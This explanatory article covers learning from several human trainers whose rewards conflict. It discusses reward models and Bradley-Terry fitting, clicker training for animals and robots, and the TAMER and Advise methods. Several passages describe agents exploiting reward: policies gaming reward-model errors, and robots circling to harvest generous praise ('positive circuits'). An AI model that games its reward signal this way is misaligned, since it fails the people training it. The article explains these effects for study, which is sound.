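# Learning from several human trainers whose rewards conflict

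## What it means to train an agent by reward, and how trainers come to conflict

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical rewards. After each action, the agent receives a number indicating how good the action was, and over many rounds it shifts towards the actions that bring high numbers. For a chess program, the reward can come from the rules of the game, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write such a rule, so a person, called a trainer, watches the agent and supplies the reward by pressing a button, giving a rating or picking the better of two results. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, get part of their behaviour from many trainers, whose judgements often conflict.

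The same problem arises with a much smaller machine, a music player in a room that Ana, Ben and Chloe share. After each track, the player picks jazz, techno, quiet piano or silence. Each person has a remote control with plus and minus buttons that send the player +1 or −1. Ana likes jazz, Ben likes techno, and Chloe mostly wants to read. Nobody has programmed these preferences into the player.

### Situation, action, reward

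The situation, which textbooks call the state, is whatever the player can detect before it chooses: the hour, who is in the room and what was on last. The action is its choice of the next track. The reward signal is the +1 or −1 that follows, or 0 if nobody presses anything. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and learning means changing those probabilities. On a weekday evening with Ana alone in the room, the policy might give jazz a probability of 70 percent, piano 20 percent and silence 10 percent.

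A player that chased each single press would do badly, because actions have consequences later on. Suppose loud techno earns a plus from Ben at once, and then Chloe comes in, annoyed, and presses minus on the next two tracks whatever they are. The quantity that counts is the return, the reward a policy collects over time. A common way to add it up gives later rewards less weight:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

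Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the techno track comes to 1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −0.71. Nobody presses anything when quiet piano plays, so it comes to 0 and is the better choice, even though its immediate reward is lower.

The player can't see future presses when it chooses, so it uses a value function, which estimates the return to expect from a situation, or from an action in that situation. Suppose the estimate for jazz on a quiet evening is 0.2, the player puts jazz on, and the return is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the player moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the result, to 0.28. After enough evenings the estimates settle near the true averages, if the people keep behaving as before, and the policy can favour the actions with the highest values. The player also has to pick something at random now and then, because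 it learns nothing about music it never plays.

### When a person supplies the number

A program that computes reward does it exactly, at every step, for as long as the experiment runs. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) used a maze where software deducted 0.01 for each step and added 1 at the goal. They then added a second source of reward, an observer who judged each move. They criticized earlier experiments for sometimes treating such observers like software. They argued that a real person can rate an action "good" or "bad" but struggles to give fine-grained scores. A real person also reacts late, misses some actions, and stops giving feedback before the agent has finished learning.

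Arakawa and colleagues found that late feedback could harm existing learning algorithms that treated it as immediate. In their simulation, the observer's verdict arrived in the same step 30 percent of the time, one step late 60 percent of the time and two steps late 10 percent of the time. An agent that credits every verdict to its current action would therefore blame or praise the wrong action 70 percent of the time. Their main tests used programs in place of human observers, so the result is about how algorithms perform under an assumed pattern of delay and doesn't measure how slow people are.

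The pace of the task also matters. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) judged from their own experience and from studies of reaction times that a person can label a particular action when actions are several seconds apart, but not when there are several per second. A music player is slow enough, but mistakes can still happen when the track changes, as when Ben presses minus at the end of a song he can't stand and the player applies it to the next one.

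When a program computes the reward, a zero simply means zero, but when Chloe gives no reward, she might be content, deep in her book, or gone. Knox and Stone had their agent learn nothing from silence because the trainer may have stopped paying attention, or may have quit because the agent was already doing well. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) reports the second pattern among people training Cobot, a program that learned from the users of an online chat world. Satisfied users tended to stop giving any feedback, good or bad. A music player that treated falling reward as failure would therefore abandon the music its listeners were happy with.

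Attention takes effort, too, and *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes constant attention from a human teacher as sometimes unrealistic. Mood also affects the rewards a trainer gives. Isbell and colleagues saw preferences change as users grew bored or irritated with something they had once enjoyed. Such a change, in what a trainer wants or in how the trainer gives feedback, is called drift. Ana may reward a jazz record on Monday and punish the same record on Friday without making a mistake on either day.

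Despite these problems, training by human reward has the large advantage that nobody has to write a reward function first. Knox and Stone showed in two tasks that people with no special training could teach an agent this way. This matters for goals such as a pleasant evening in a shared room, for which nobody is likely to write a reward function.

### Ratings, comparisons and reward models

When Ana presses plus or minus, she gives evaluative feedback, which is a judgment of what the agent did. In a demonstration, she would put the record on herself, and in an instruction, she would ask for it. In a preference comparison, the player offers two tracks, A and B, and Ana picks the better one. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of 141 papers, classifies both comparisons and ratings as evaluative feedback, which is reasonable if one sorts by what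 the trainer intends. But they carry different information, because a minus means that Ana disliked the track, while her choice of A over B doesn't show whether she liked either one.

Comparisons are easier to give than ratings. To rate a track 7 out of 10, Ana has to keep a consistent scale in her head from one day to the next, but she can choose between two tracks without one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes comparisons as often easier and more reliable than numerical scores. For language models, the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) also points out that most people find it far easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The survey's running example is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and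 advised checking a recent source, and the trainer preferred that answer.

Comparisons aren't yet rewards, though. The agent needs a number for each action, including actions that no trainer has ever seen. So developers fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts the ratings or choices people would give, and use its output as the reward in training. The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a hidden score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

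P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, the trainer picks A half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, the trainer picks A about 73 percent of the time, rising to about 88 percent for a lead of 2 and about 95 percent for a lead of 3. The formula therefore allows for trainers who choose inconsistently, and they do so more often when the scores are close.

To fit the model, developers collect the choices and search for the scores that make those choices most probable. If Ana picked jazz over techno in 8 comparisons out of 10, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 8/2, about 1.39. Scores of 1.39 and 0 predict her choices as well as scores of 101.39 and 100, which is why Liu and colleagues stress that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. A reward model's raw output of 4 therefore doesn't mean "good" in any absolute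 sense.

The same method applies to language models on a larger scale. The situation is the user's prompt, the action is the answer, and the policy is the language model. Training raises the probability of answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving far from the language model's earlier behaviour. The penalty is there because the reward model makes errors, and a policy that exploits them enough will get high scores for poor answers.

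The formula as it stands doesn't record who made each choice. If Ana prefers jazz to techno in 9 comparisons out of 10, and Ben prefers techno in 9 out of 10, jazz wins 10 of the 20 pooled choices. The fitted gap is zero, the same as for two people who cannot tell the genres apart. If Ana instead answers 30 questions with the same consistency while Ben still answers 10, jazz wins 28 of 40 and comes out ahead by about 0.85, even though neither person's taste has changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooled comparisons don't recover a neutral "human preference", because the resulting score depends on whom the developers sampled and how they fitted the model.

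### Why two trainers send opposite signals

A music player is playing a jazz record at nine in the evening. Ana presses plus and Ben presses minus, so the player receives rewards of +1 and −1. These conflicting rewards have at least three possible explanations.

In one case, Ben has made an honest mistake. He likes the record, but he pressed the button late, in response to the advertisement before it. The right answer is that the record suits them both, and more signals will uncover it. Suppose each trainer presses the right button 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority of three trainers is then right about 90 percent of the time, and the majority of nine about 98 percent. This is the argument for averaging the signals, or for a weighted average that favors careful trainers. *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) presents a system for this situation. It merges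 good-or-bad verdicts from several imperfect trainers into one reward, and in the paper's tests it recovered the correct verdict more often than majority voting, weighted voting or a Bayesian method.

This arithmetic assumes that trainers' mistakes are unrelated, and sometimes they aren't. People who judge chatbot answers may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If most trainers share that weakness, adding more of them doesn't correct the wrong verdict and makes it look better supported.

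In another version of the story, Ben pressed the button he meant to press because he doesn't like jazz, so there is no error to remove. The average of +1 and −1 is 0, which is also what the player receives from an empty room, and a thousand more evenings of data would not change it. The player could alternate between the two people's preferences, follow whoever spends more time in the room, or settle on piano, which neither of them minds much. Each option is defensible, but each involves a choice of whom to serve and how far, and collecting more button presses won't determine which choice is right. Liu and colleagues, who approach the same problem from statistics, argue that before fitting anything, one has to decide whether the target is an average over everyone, a separate score for each group, a personal score for each user, or some compromise that holds up across all of them.

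In the last story, Ben presses minus five times even though he has nothing against the record, because he has noticed that the player drops whatever gets minuses and that techno often comes next. With a plus each from Ana and Chloe, the total is −3, and the jazz stops. Had he reported honestly, by not pressing at all, the total would have been +2. Averaging doesn't help, because Ben is exploiting the average. The player needs protection, such as a rule that counts only one press per person per track. Under that rule the total is +1 and the jazz continues. But the rule also discards honest information. On the night when Ben has a migraine and five presses are a fair report of how he feels, the player treats him as only mildly displeased.

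Manipulation usually stems from disagreement between trainers. A trainer who wants what everyone else wants has little to gain from a false report, and the economics survey accordingly identifies an incentive for strategic reporting when preferences differ between contexts or groups. Counting everyone's reported strength of feeling therefore invites exaggeration, even though it looks like the fairest response to disagreement.

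Mistaking one of these causes for another does harm. If the player treats Ben's dislike of jazz as error, it will learn to discount him as unreliable, and the more consistently he reports his taste, the less reliable he will look next to Ana and Chloe. If it treats his late presses as taste, it will spend months avoiding records he enjoys. If it treats his tactics as strong feeling, he will benefit from using them. The causes are also hard to separate in real groups of trainers. Liu and colleagues list expertise, attention, values and consistency as the ways in which trainers differ. Differences in values lead to disagreement and the other three lead mostly to error, but all four reach the reward model through the same recorded choices.

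The two numbers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is true. It helps to know how soon the press came after the track changed, whether Ben does the same next week, and what he presses when he is alone in the room and has nobody to outvote. Late presses should fall on all kinds of music, while presses from a real dislike should keep falling on jazz. A tactic is harder to spot, because Ben can keep it up for as long as it works.

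## What animal training contributed

Animal trainers dealt with late and ambiguous rewards long before anyone trained a computer program with a reward button. A dog that gets a biscuit has to connect it to one of the many things it did in the last few seconds, just as the music player has to connect Ben's late minus to the right track. Trainers solve this problem with a short sound that marks the right moment. In the early 2000s, two groups of researchers built the same method into a robot dog and an animated one.

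### Reward, click and shaping

The method is based on operant conditioning, a theory the psychologist B. F. Skinner set out in 1938. In this theory, an animal learns from the consequences of its behaviour. Behaviour becomes more likely if it immediately brings something desirable (reinforcement) and less likely if it immediately brings something unpleasant (punishment).

Even a short delay weakens the effect. *How clicker training works* (Feng, Howell and Bennett, 2016), a research review, cites a 1948 experiment in which rats learned to tell black from white. Rats that were rewarded at once needed a median of 20 trials, and rats that waited five seconds needed 580. Another group also waited five seconds, but immediately after choosing, they heard or saw a signal that predicted the reward. They needed 155 trials, so the signal eliminated about three quarters of the extra trials caused by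 the delay.

Food is a primary reinforcer because an animal values it without training. A sound that has come before food often enough becomes a secondary, or conditioned, reinforcer and can then strengthen behaviour itself. When a trainer uses such a sound to identify the action that earned the reward, the sound is a marker signal.

The clicker is a hand-held device that makes a short, sharp sound. According to behavioranalysishistory's *Modern Training and Clicker Training for Pet Owners*, Keller and Marian Breland of Animal Behavior Enterprises were the first to train dogs with one, using tin toy crickets. Karen Pryor, a dolphin trainer who turned to dogs, later popularized the method in her book *Don't Shoot the Dog!* The method is practical because a handler on the far side of a field can't get food to a dog within a second, but the dog can hear a click in time.

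The click also helps with shaping, which can produce behaviour that an animal would almost never show unprompted. *Training of autonomous robots*, Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer's patent for a robot version of clicker training, describes how to teach a real dog to spin clockwise. The trainer clicks and gives the dog a treat 20 to 50 times, until the sound alone visibly excites it. Next the trainer clicks at the slightest movement of the head to the right. Once the dog makes that movement consistently, the trainer clicks only when it starts to turn its body. The trainer keeps raising the requirement until the dog completes a full turn. The trainer introduces the command word only then, because a dog that hears "spin" while standing still can't connect the word to the movement.

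On this account, the trainer gives a treat only when the animal finishes the spin. Feng and colleagues instead describe trainers as usually following a click with food as soon as they can. The choice between these practices depends on how a click affects the animal, which trainers disagree about.

### Three explanations of the click

Trainers call the click a reinforcer, a marker or a bridge, often interchangeably. Feng and colleagues treated the three terms as hypotheses with different predictions, though more than one can be true. If the click is a reinforcer, it should work without food for a while, but only after the trainer has paired it with food. If it is a marker, which draws the animal's attention to a moment and triggers a memory search for what just happened, it should work without any pairing. If it bridges the time between action and food, a sound that fills more of that time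 should work better.

The reinforcement hypothesis has the best support. Skinner played a sound to four rats together with food 60 times, then put a lever in the cage. Pressing it produced the sound but never food. The rats pressed it at a high rate at first but had almost stopped within 30 to 50 trials. Feng and colleagues list 14 studies of monkeys, pigeons and rats that tested some form of the hypothesis, and none contradicted it. The decline in responding is just as well documented. In one experiment, horses pushed a flap more often for a sound that had predicted food than for a neutral one, but the difference had disappeared by the second half hour.

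Research on dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to each other, fits this pattern. Once a sound reliably predicts a reward, dopamine rises at the sound and doesn't rise again when the reward arrives. If the reward doesn't arrive, dopamine falls below its normal level. On the leading account, the cells that release dopamine respond to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. The music player used the same kind of difference to correct its estimate for jazz, a return of 1 minus an expected 0.2.

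The evidence on marking is mixed. In a 1983 experiment, rats had to learn which arm of a T-shaped maze led to food, and some of them got a sound, a light or a touch whenever they chose an arm, right or wrong. These rats learned in fewer trials than rats without the signal, even though it didn't indicate which choice was correct. Ben Williams ran a similar comparison in 1991 and found that rats that received a signal after every choice did no better than rats with no signal, while rats that received it only after correct choices learned fastest. Feng and colleagues hesitate to call this a refutation, since the signals in the two experiments may have differed in how noticeable they were.

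There is little evidence for bridging beyond a few experiments with pigeons. The birds pecked more at a light when a longer sound filled the gap between the light and food than when a shorter one did. But a longer sound may be a stronger reinforcer, so this result is weak evidence for bridging. Feng and colleagues conclude that clicks most likely act as reinforcers, provided the trainer pairs them with food often enough and keeps doing so.

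In most direct tests, training with a clicker and food has worked no better than training with food alone. Feng and colleagues found five comparisons in horses, goats and dogs, and only the goats learned faster with a signal. Smith and Davis (2008) found that dogs trained with a clicker learned to touch a cone no sooner than dogs trained without one, though they kept touching it longer once the food stopped. Chiandetti, Avella and colleagues (2016), in *Can clicker training facilitate conditioning in dogs?*, trained 51 dogs with a clicker and food, a spoken word and food, or food alone, and the three groups did equally well.

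*The click is not the trick* (Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues, 2021) later reported the largest of these tests, three experiments with about 75 to 90 shelter puppies in each. When puppies had to sit for longer and longer, those that got only food reached a higher level than those that also heard a spoken signal, and the clicker group fell in between. The method made no difference in two tasks that involved touching a target with the nose.

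These results don't contradict the experiment with the waiting rats. In a small pen the trainer can hand over a piece of hot dog almost at once, so there is very little delay for the click to bridge. The puppies also had only 20 pairings of sound and food before training began, compared with the 50 to 200 that Skinner used. *Comparing trainers' reports of clicker use to the use of clickers* (Feng, Howell and Bennett, 2017) suggests more generally that researchers and professional trainers use clickers differently, and that this may explain the conflicting findings. For now, the case for a marker signal is strongest when the reward has to come late.

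### Teaching a robot dog to dig

Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002), in *Robotic clicker training*, adapted clicker training to an enhanced version of AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot. Yoon, Burke and colleagues (2000) had already applied it to an animated character in *Interactive Training for Synthetic Characters*. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes an earlier use of shaping, in which a mobile robot learned several tasks from the same innate behaviours.

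AIBO came with many ready-made behaviours and switched between them according to its internal drives and surroundings. It chased balls constantly but almost never performed its special dances and gymnastic moves, which an owner might well want to see on command. Kaplan and Oudeyer first had a prototype perform random behaviours while a trainer waited for it to sit and then said "sit". This took too long when the list of behaviours was long.

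An invented example shows how many tries guidance can save. Suppose the robot picks one of ten behaviours at random at every step, and it can dig only after it has sat down and then lifted a paw. The chance of three right picks in a row is 1 in 1,000. If the trainer can approve each step, and the robot stays close to whatever earned the approval, each step takes ten picks on average, so the robot digs after about 30.

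For this to work, the robot needs a definition of "close". Kaplan and Oudeyer considered describing each behaviour by its features, such as the starting position, the body part and the apparent purpose. They preferred a graph in which each behaviour is a point and each link gives the probability that the robot will go from one behaviour to the next. The graph rules out changes that AIBO's body can't make, and it can keep the dances rare.

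The robot responds to two kinds of reward signal. The primary reinforcer, whose meaning is built in, is either a pat on the head, which a pressure sensor detects, or the word "Bravo". The secondary reinforcer is a word the owner chooses, in this case "good". The owner teaches it by saying "good" followed by "Bravo" more than 30 times, or by pressing the robot's left front foot twice to mark the next signal as the one to register. After "good", the program tries behaviours near the one that earned it. After "Bravo", it stores what the robot has done and waits for a command word.

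To teach the robot to dig, the trainer first says "good" when it sits down. The robot then tries behaviours that it can reach from a sitting position. It pushes with both front legs, and the trainer says nothing. It lifts its left front paw as if to wave, and the trainer says "good" again because digging uses the same paw. When it digs, the trainer says "Bravo!" and gives the command word. The robot can blink to prompt the trainer to repeat the word, and it hangs its head if the repetition doesn't match.

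By now the robot has stored sitting, waving and digging. The rewards so far don't show whether the command refers to all three or only to the last. To test this, the robot performs the whole sequence at the next command. If "Bravo" follows, the command means the whole sequence. If not, the robot leaves out steps until a shorter version, possibly digging alone, earns a "Bravo". Unlike most of the systems in the previous section, this one checks which behavior the reward was for.

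"Good" works differently from a click because AIBO's designers programmed it to direct the robot's next search. With the horses, the sound lost its advantage over a neutral one when food no longer followed it, but nothing in AIBO's procedure weakens "good" if "Bravo" is slow to come. The robot therefore doesn't need the constant treats that a dog's trainer has to supply. Kaplan and colleagues called the method promising for teaching unusual behaviours and sequences. The digging lesson is a demonstration that supports this, but it didn't test whether owners could teach the same behaviour faster with another method.

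The graph is the weak point because, as Kaplan and Oudeyer warn, trainers can disagree a great deal about whether a given step goes in the right direction. When teaching AIBO to dig, one trainer might say "good" when it kicks a ball, since a kick uses a front leg, while another might stay silent until it sits. Either route can lead to digging. They thought the better remedy was to let the graph adapt, so that each "good" makes the preceding step more probable in future and the robot comes to favour the steps its trainer finds natural.

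This suits a single owner. If two owners take turns, both change the same probabilities, and AIBO may end up with a mixture of routes that neither finds natural. The stored sequence has the same weakness, because a bystander's "good" would add another step to the command's sequence. The pressure sensor on the robot's head registers a pat but doesn't identify who gave it.

### An animated dog that learns its own cues

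Bruce Blumberg and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab built a trainable animated dog and described it the same year in *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters*. They also used clicker training, but whereas AIBO's designers had fixed the list of behaviours in advance, the animated dog had to learn which actions led to rewards, which of the trainer's sounds mattered, and how to put together movements that were not on its list.

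The trainer clicks when the animated dog does something worth keeping, and the dog then does it more often. If the trainer has also been saying a word at about that moment, the program can learn the sound pattern and connect it with the action, so the word becomes a cue. To create a new movement, the program looks for a new path through the poses the dog's body can take, and a path that brings reward can become a separate action.

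Blumberg and colleagues argued that these problems are easier to solve together than one at a time. If a dog is rewarded for sitting just after the trainer says "sit", that one reward is evidence both that sitting is worth repeating and that the word is worth telling apart from other sounds. Learning more from each reward means needing fewer of them, which matters when the rewards come from a person who will soon get bored.

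The dog learned single actions on command but couldn't learn sequences. *Sequence Learning by Backward Chaining in Synthetic Characters* reports an extension that let it notice, from only a handful of examples, when reward consistently followed a series of actions. One trainer can be that consistent with some care, but if two trainers have different ideas of the right series, their combined rewards may look like noise even when each trainer is perfectly consistent.

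### One animal, several handlers

Unlike AIBO's pressure sensor, real animals respond differently to different people. In *Training Reduces Stress in Human-Socialised Wolves*, a study of trained dogs and wolves, the trainer's identity explained 22.8 percent of the variation in the animals' performance. *Can Dogs' Origins and Interactions with Humans Affect Their Accomplishments?* links the responses of shelter dogs and pet dogs to their trainers' attentiveness and tone of voice.

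*You Are Not My Handler!* (Jamieson, Baxter and Murray, 2018) reports the clearest experiment on a change of handler. Nine dogs trained for three months to find Bengal tiger droppings among other samples. Each dog then searched lines of bricks with the woman who had trained it and with a woman it met on the first day of testing. The new handler had read notes on every dog and practised with them for about half an hour, and she used the same cue, "find". Each dog faced 144 samples with each handler.

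The dogs found significantly more of the targets with their own trainer than with the newcomer (p = 0.045), and they improved from session to session only with their trainer. With the newcomer, they spent more time distracted, and three of the nine never pointed out a target. When a dog signaled a find, it was right on average 80.9 percent of the time with the trainer and 53.5 percent with the newcomer, although with so few dogs that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.114).

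The study had only two handlers, so it can't separate the effect of being a stranger from other differences between the two women. It also doesn't test conflicting rewards, because both women rewarded the same thing.

In *Multiple handlers, several owner changes and short relationship lengths affect horses' responses* (2022), Océane Liehrmann and colleagues compared 76 horses with different numbers of regular handlers. They asked the horses to walk over unfamiliar surfaces and to let a person touch them with an unfamiliar object. According to *horses prefer their hoomans*, Horse Canada's news report on the study, 68 percent of the horses with several regular handlers were reluctant to step on the new surface, compared with 25 percent of those with one. Of the horses with several handlers, 26 percent refused to be touched with the object, compared with 13 percent of those with one.

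These are large differences, but the researchers didn't assign horses to handlers. A nervous horse may be given more handlers because it is nervous, and the life of a horse with many handlers probably differs in other ways too. The tests also measured wariness of new things, and a wary horse can still be a good learner.

The evidence on several trainers is thin, and none of these studies tested the case that matters most here, in which one handler rewards what another punishes. The closest is Williams's single-signal experiment, in which rats gained nothing from a signal that followed both right and wrong choices. An animal hears something very similar when two people click for opposite behaviors.

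Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe get a dog. Ana gives it a treat when it greets her by sitting, Ben gives it one when it jumps up, and the two of them are at home equally often. If the dog greets everyone the same way, sitting and jumping each earn a treat half the time, so it has no reason to prefer either. But if it learns to sit for Ana and jump for Ben, it gets a treat every time. That resolves the conflict between those two, though the dog still hasn't learned how to greet Chloe. Operant conditioning predicts that the dog will learn to greet Ana and Ben differently, but the handler studies didn't test this.

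### Agreeing on the rules

People who train an animal together can avoid conflicting rewards by agreeing on the rules before they start. They choose one word for each command, so that "down" doesn't mean "lie down" from Ana and "get off the sofa" from Ben. They also decide which behavior earns a click, such as having all four paws on the floor, and which behavior nobody will reward, even if they find it charming.

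When shaping a behavior, trainers need to keep track of the current step as well as the goal, because the requirement keeps changing. Suppose Ana and Ben are teaching a dog to spin. If Ana now requires it to turn its body, and Ben still clicks when it moves its head, he is rewarding a movement that Ana has stopped accepting. Neither is making a mistake by their own standard. Someone who missed the last session needs to hear what the current step is before picking up the clicker.

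It is unclear how much such agreements help. Jamieson and colleagues briefed the new handler and gave her the established cue, but the dogs still did worse with her. Agreeing on cues makes the signals consistent, but it doesn't make the dog trust a stranger. The dogs might have done even worse without the briefing, but the experiment had no unbriefed handler for comparison.

An agreement also requires people to want the same thing, or to negotiate until they do. If Ana likes the dog on the sofa and Chloe can't bear it, a list of cues won't help until they agree on a compromise, such as letting the dog lie on a blanket at one end. With animals, the people resolve the conflict among themselves, and the learner receives one consistent set of rewards. That may be why the methods robotics borrowed contain so little about conflicting trainers.

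Strangers have no meeting at which to define the cue, and they often don't know what others rewarded before they arrived or which stage the training has reached. The users of LambdaMOO, the online chat world where Cobot learned, joined and left as they pleased, and nobody had asked them to agree on what Cobot should do. When trainers like these reward opposite things, the program receives conflicting rewards that no one has reconciled.

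## How to read one person's reward

Suppose Ana is home alone and the music player has played only techno all evening. When it switches to soft rock, she presses plus because she prefers it to techno. A month later the player has learned to play jazz, which is what she wanted all along, and when it tries soft rock again she presses minus. The player has now received +1 and −1 for the same action in the same situation, even though her taste hasn't changed and she pressed the button she meant to both times.

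A person's reward can depend on how well the agent usually does, on what the person hopes it will do next, and on whether the person tends to praise or to correct, whereas a program that deducts 0.01 for each step in a maze does so no matter how well the agent did the day before. A program that learns from people therefore needs a rule for interpreting their rewards. Researchers have proposed several, which can lead to opposite conclusions from the same rewards.

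### People use the button for more than judging

In *Teachable robots* (2008), Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal studied 18 people who trained a simulated agent in a virtual kitchen. The agent added each person's reward to the reward from the task itself and tried to maximize the discounted total, with a discount factor of 0.75. It therefore treated the person as part of the environment. But the people changed how they trained as they formed an idea of how the agent learned.

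The trainers were also generous. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) report that 16 of the 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was generally at its worst. Over all the sessions, 69.8 percent of the reward signals were positive.

Some of the praise was for things the agent hadn't done yet. If the agent turns towards the flour, a person may press plus to urge it to pick the flour up, but the agent will treat the plus as a reward for turning. Some of the praise was encouragement. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, reports that people used the reward button less for encouragement when Thomaz and Breazeal gave them a separate button for motivating the agent. So the meaning of a plus depends partly on which other buttons the trainer has.

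Trainers don't always adapt their feedback, though. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) cite an experiment in which trainers gave much the same feedback whether they thought the agent could learn or thought they were judging a fixed performance.

### Why praise doesn't add up

Trainers were generous outside the kitchen task too. Knox and Stone went back to two earlier experiments, in which 27 people had taught a program to play the puzzle game Tetris and 19 had taught a simulated car to climb out of a valley. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris programs never learned to clear ten lines a game, and their trainers still rewarded them more than they punished them.

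A program that maximizes return can exploit this. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in ten steps and its trainer gives +1 for each. The robot can also walk in a circle and average 0.5 per step, because the trainer praises every step that happens to point the right way. The trip ends after ten steps, but the robot can circle forever. With γ = 0.99, the trip is worth about 9.6 and the circle is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, so the robot circles. With γ = 0.7, the trip is worth about 3.2 and the circle about 1.7, so the robot walks to the goal.

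Knox and Stone called such loops positive circuits and looked for them in an experiment with people recruited online. Each person trained a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each robot used one of five values of γ from 0 to 1. After removing unusable sessions, the researchers had data from 42 trainers. Robots with a higher γ did worse, and the difference between the two extremes was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0006). Of the trainers, 86.6 percent created at least one positive circuit.

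The trainers tried to adjust. All gave more reward than punishment when γ was 0, but most gave more punishment than reward when γ was 0.99 or above. One trainer of a robot with γ = 0.9 complained that it barely responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

The same problem appeared in the car task, where Knox and Stone modeled each of the 19 trainers' rewards and had a new program maximize the predicted reward. With γ = 1, all 19 versions got the worst possible score on the task, yet collected more predicted reward per attempt than with γ = 0. The trainers had originally trained a program that considered only immediate reward, and they might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently. The grid experiment is better evidence because each person trained the program being tested.

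Designers were already making agents more short-sighted when a person supplied the reward. Most of the systems Knox and Stone reviewed used a discount factor γ between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas designers who program the reward rarely go below 0.9. But an agent that looks only at the next reward can learn which moves its trainer likes, not what those moves are meant to achieve, so the trainer has to direct it move by move.

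The loops also depend on the task ending at the goal, which cuts off the praise. When Knox and Stone sent the robot back to the start after it found the water, and let later rewards count towards earlier moves, it generally did well at every γ below 1. There was also some evidence that the far-sighted robots learned where the water was, which would help them if their usual route were blocked. This worked in a grid small enough for the program to keep recalculating the value of every square. When the program updated nearby squares more often than distant ones, as programs for larger tasks usually must, the generous praise caused trouble again.

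### TAMER: predicting the press

In 2009, Knox and Stone had proposed a method that avoids the sum altogether. They called it TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. It learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the reward the trainer will give for action a in situation s, and it takes the action with the highest prediction:

a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

When the trainer gives a reward h, the program moves its prediction part of the way towards it:

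new Ĥ = old Ĥ + step size × (h − old Ĥ)

When the music player corrected its value estimates in the same way, the target was a return, which includes later rewards. Here the target is only Ana's press. The reasoning is that a person who presses a button has already thought about the consequences. If Ana knows that loud techno will bring Chloe in to complain, she can press minus as soon as it starts, and the player doesn't have to learn the connection from Chloe's presses ten minutes later.

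In many tasks, TAMER doesn't need random exploration. If the action with the highest predicted reward is a bad one, the trainer keeps punishing it until another action's predicted reward is higher, and the player tries that one instead. This fails when there is a good action the trainer doesn't know about.

To deal with late presses, TAMER spreads each reward over recent actions according to how likely the trainer was to mean each one. In the car task, an action lasted about 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that people responded after 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The action before it gets 25 percent of the credit, and the two before that get 37.5 percent each.

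Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris and 19 trained it on a car task, and at least a quarter of each group couldn't program. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers got TAMER to clear an average of about 66 lines by its third game. The best programs that learned without a person eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in their first 500 games. In the car task, TAMER beat a conventional learning program over the first five attempts, but a version of that program tuned for longer training then caught up. With the five worst trainers, TAMER did somewhat worse than that version. A person's reward seems useful for reaching decent performance quickly but poor for reaching excellent performance, which makes sense if the agent can't learn more than its trainer knows how to reward.

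*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to tasks in which a situation takes many more numbers to describe. It still treats a press as an example of the reward to predict.

Under that reading, a reward can discourage the action it was meant to encourage, as MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) demonstrated on a wheeled robot in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They used a rapid burst of rewards, which the program added together, to teach it to stay, and then taught it to drive forward. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they gave it a single reward for staying, it drove forward.

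Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the burst had raised the predicted reward for staying to 5, and the prediction for driving forward was 3. A single press is worth 1. With a step size of 0.6, the prediction for staying falls to 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6, which is lower than the prediction for driving forward. The trainer meant "yes, keep doing that", but the press lowered the prediction for staying because its reward was less than predicted.

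### Advise: counting presses as evidence

In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues proposed Advise, a method that avoids this mistake. It treats each press as evidence about whether the action was right, and a plus can only make it more likely that the action was right.

The calculation starts from a consistency C, the probability that the trainer's feedback on an action is correct. Before any feedback, the action is as likely to be right as wrong. If it is right, each plus has probability C and each minus has probability 1 − C, and if it is wrong these are reversed. As long as the trainer's mistakes are independent, a plus and a minus cancel exactly, and only the difference d between the number of pluses and the number of minuses matters:

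P(action is right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

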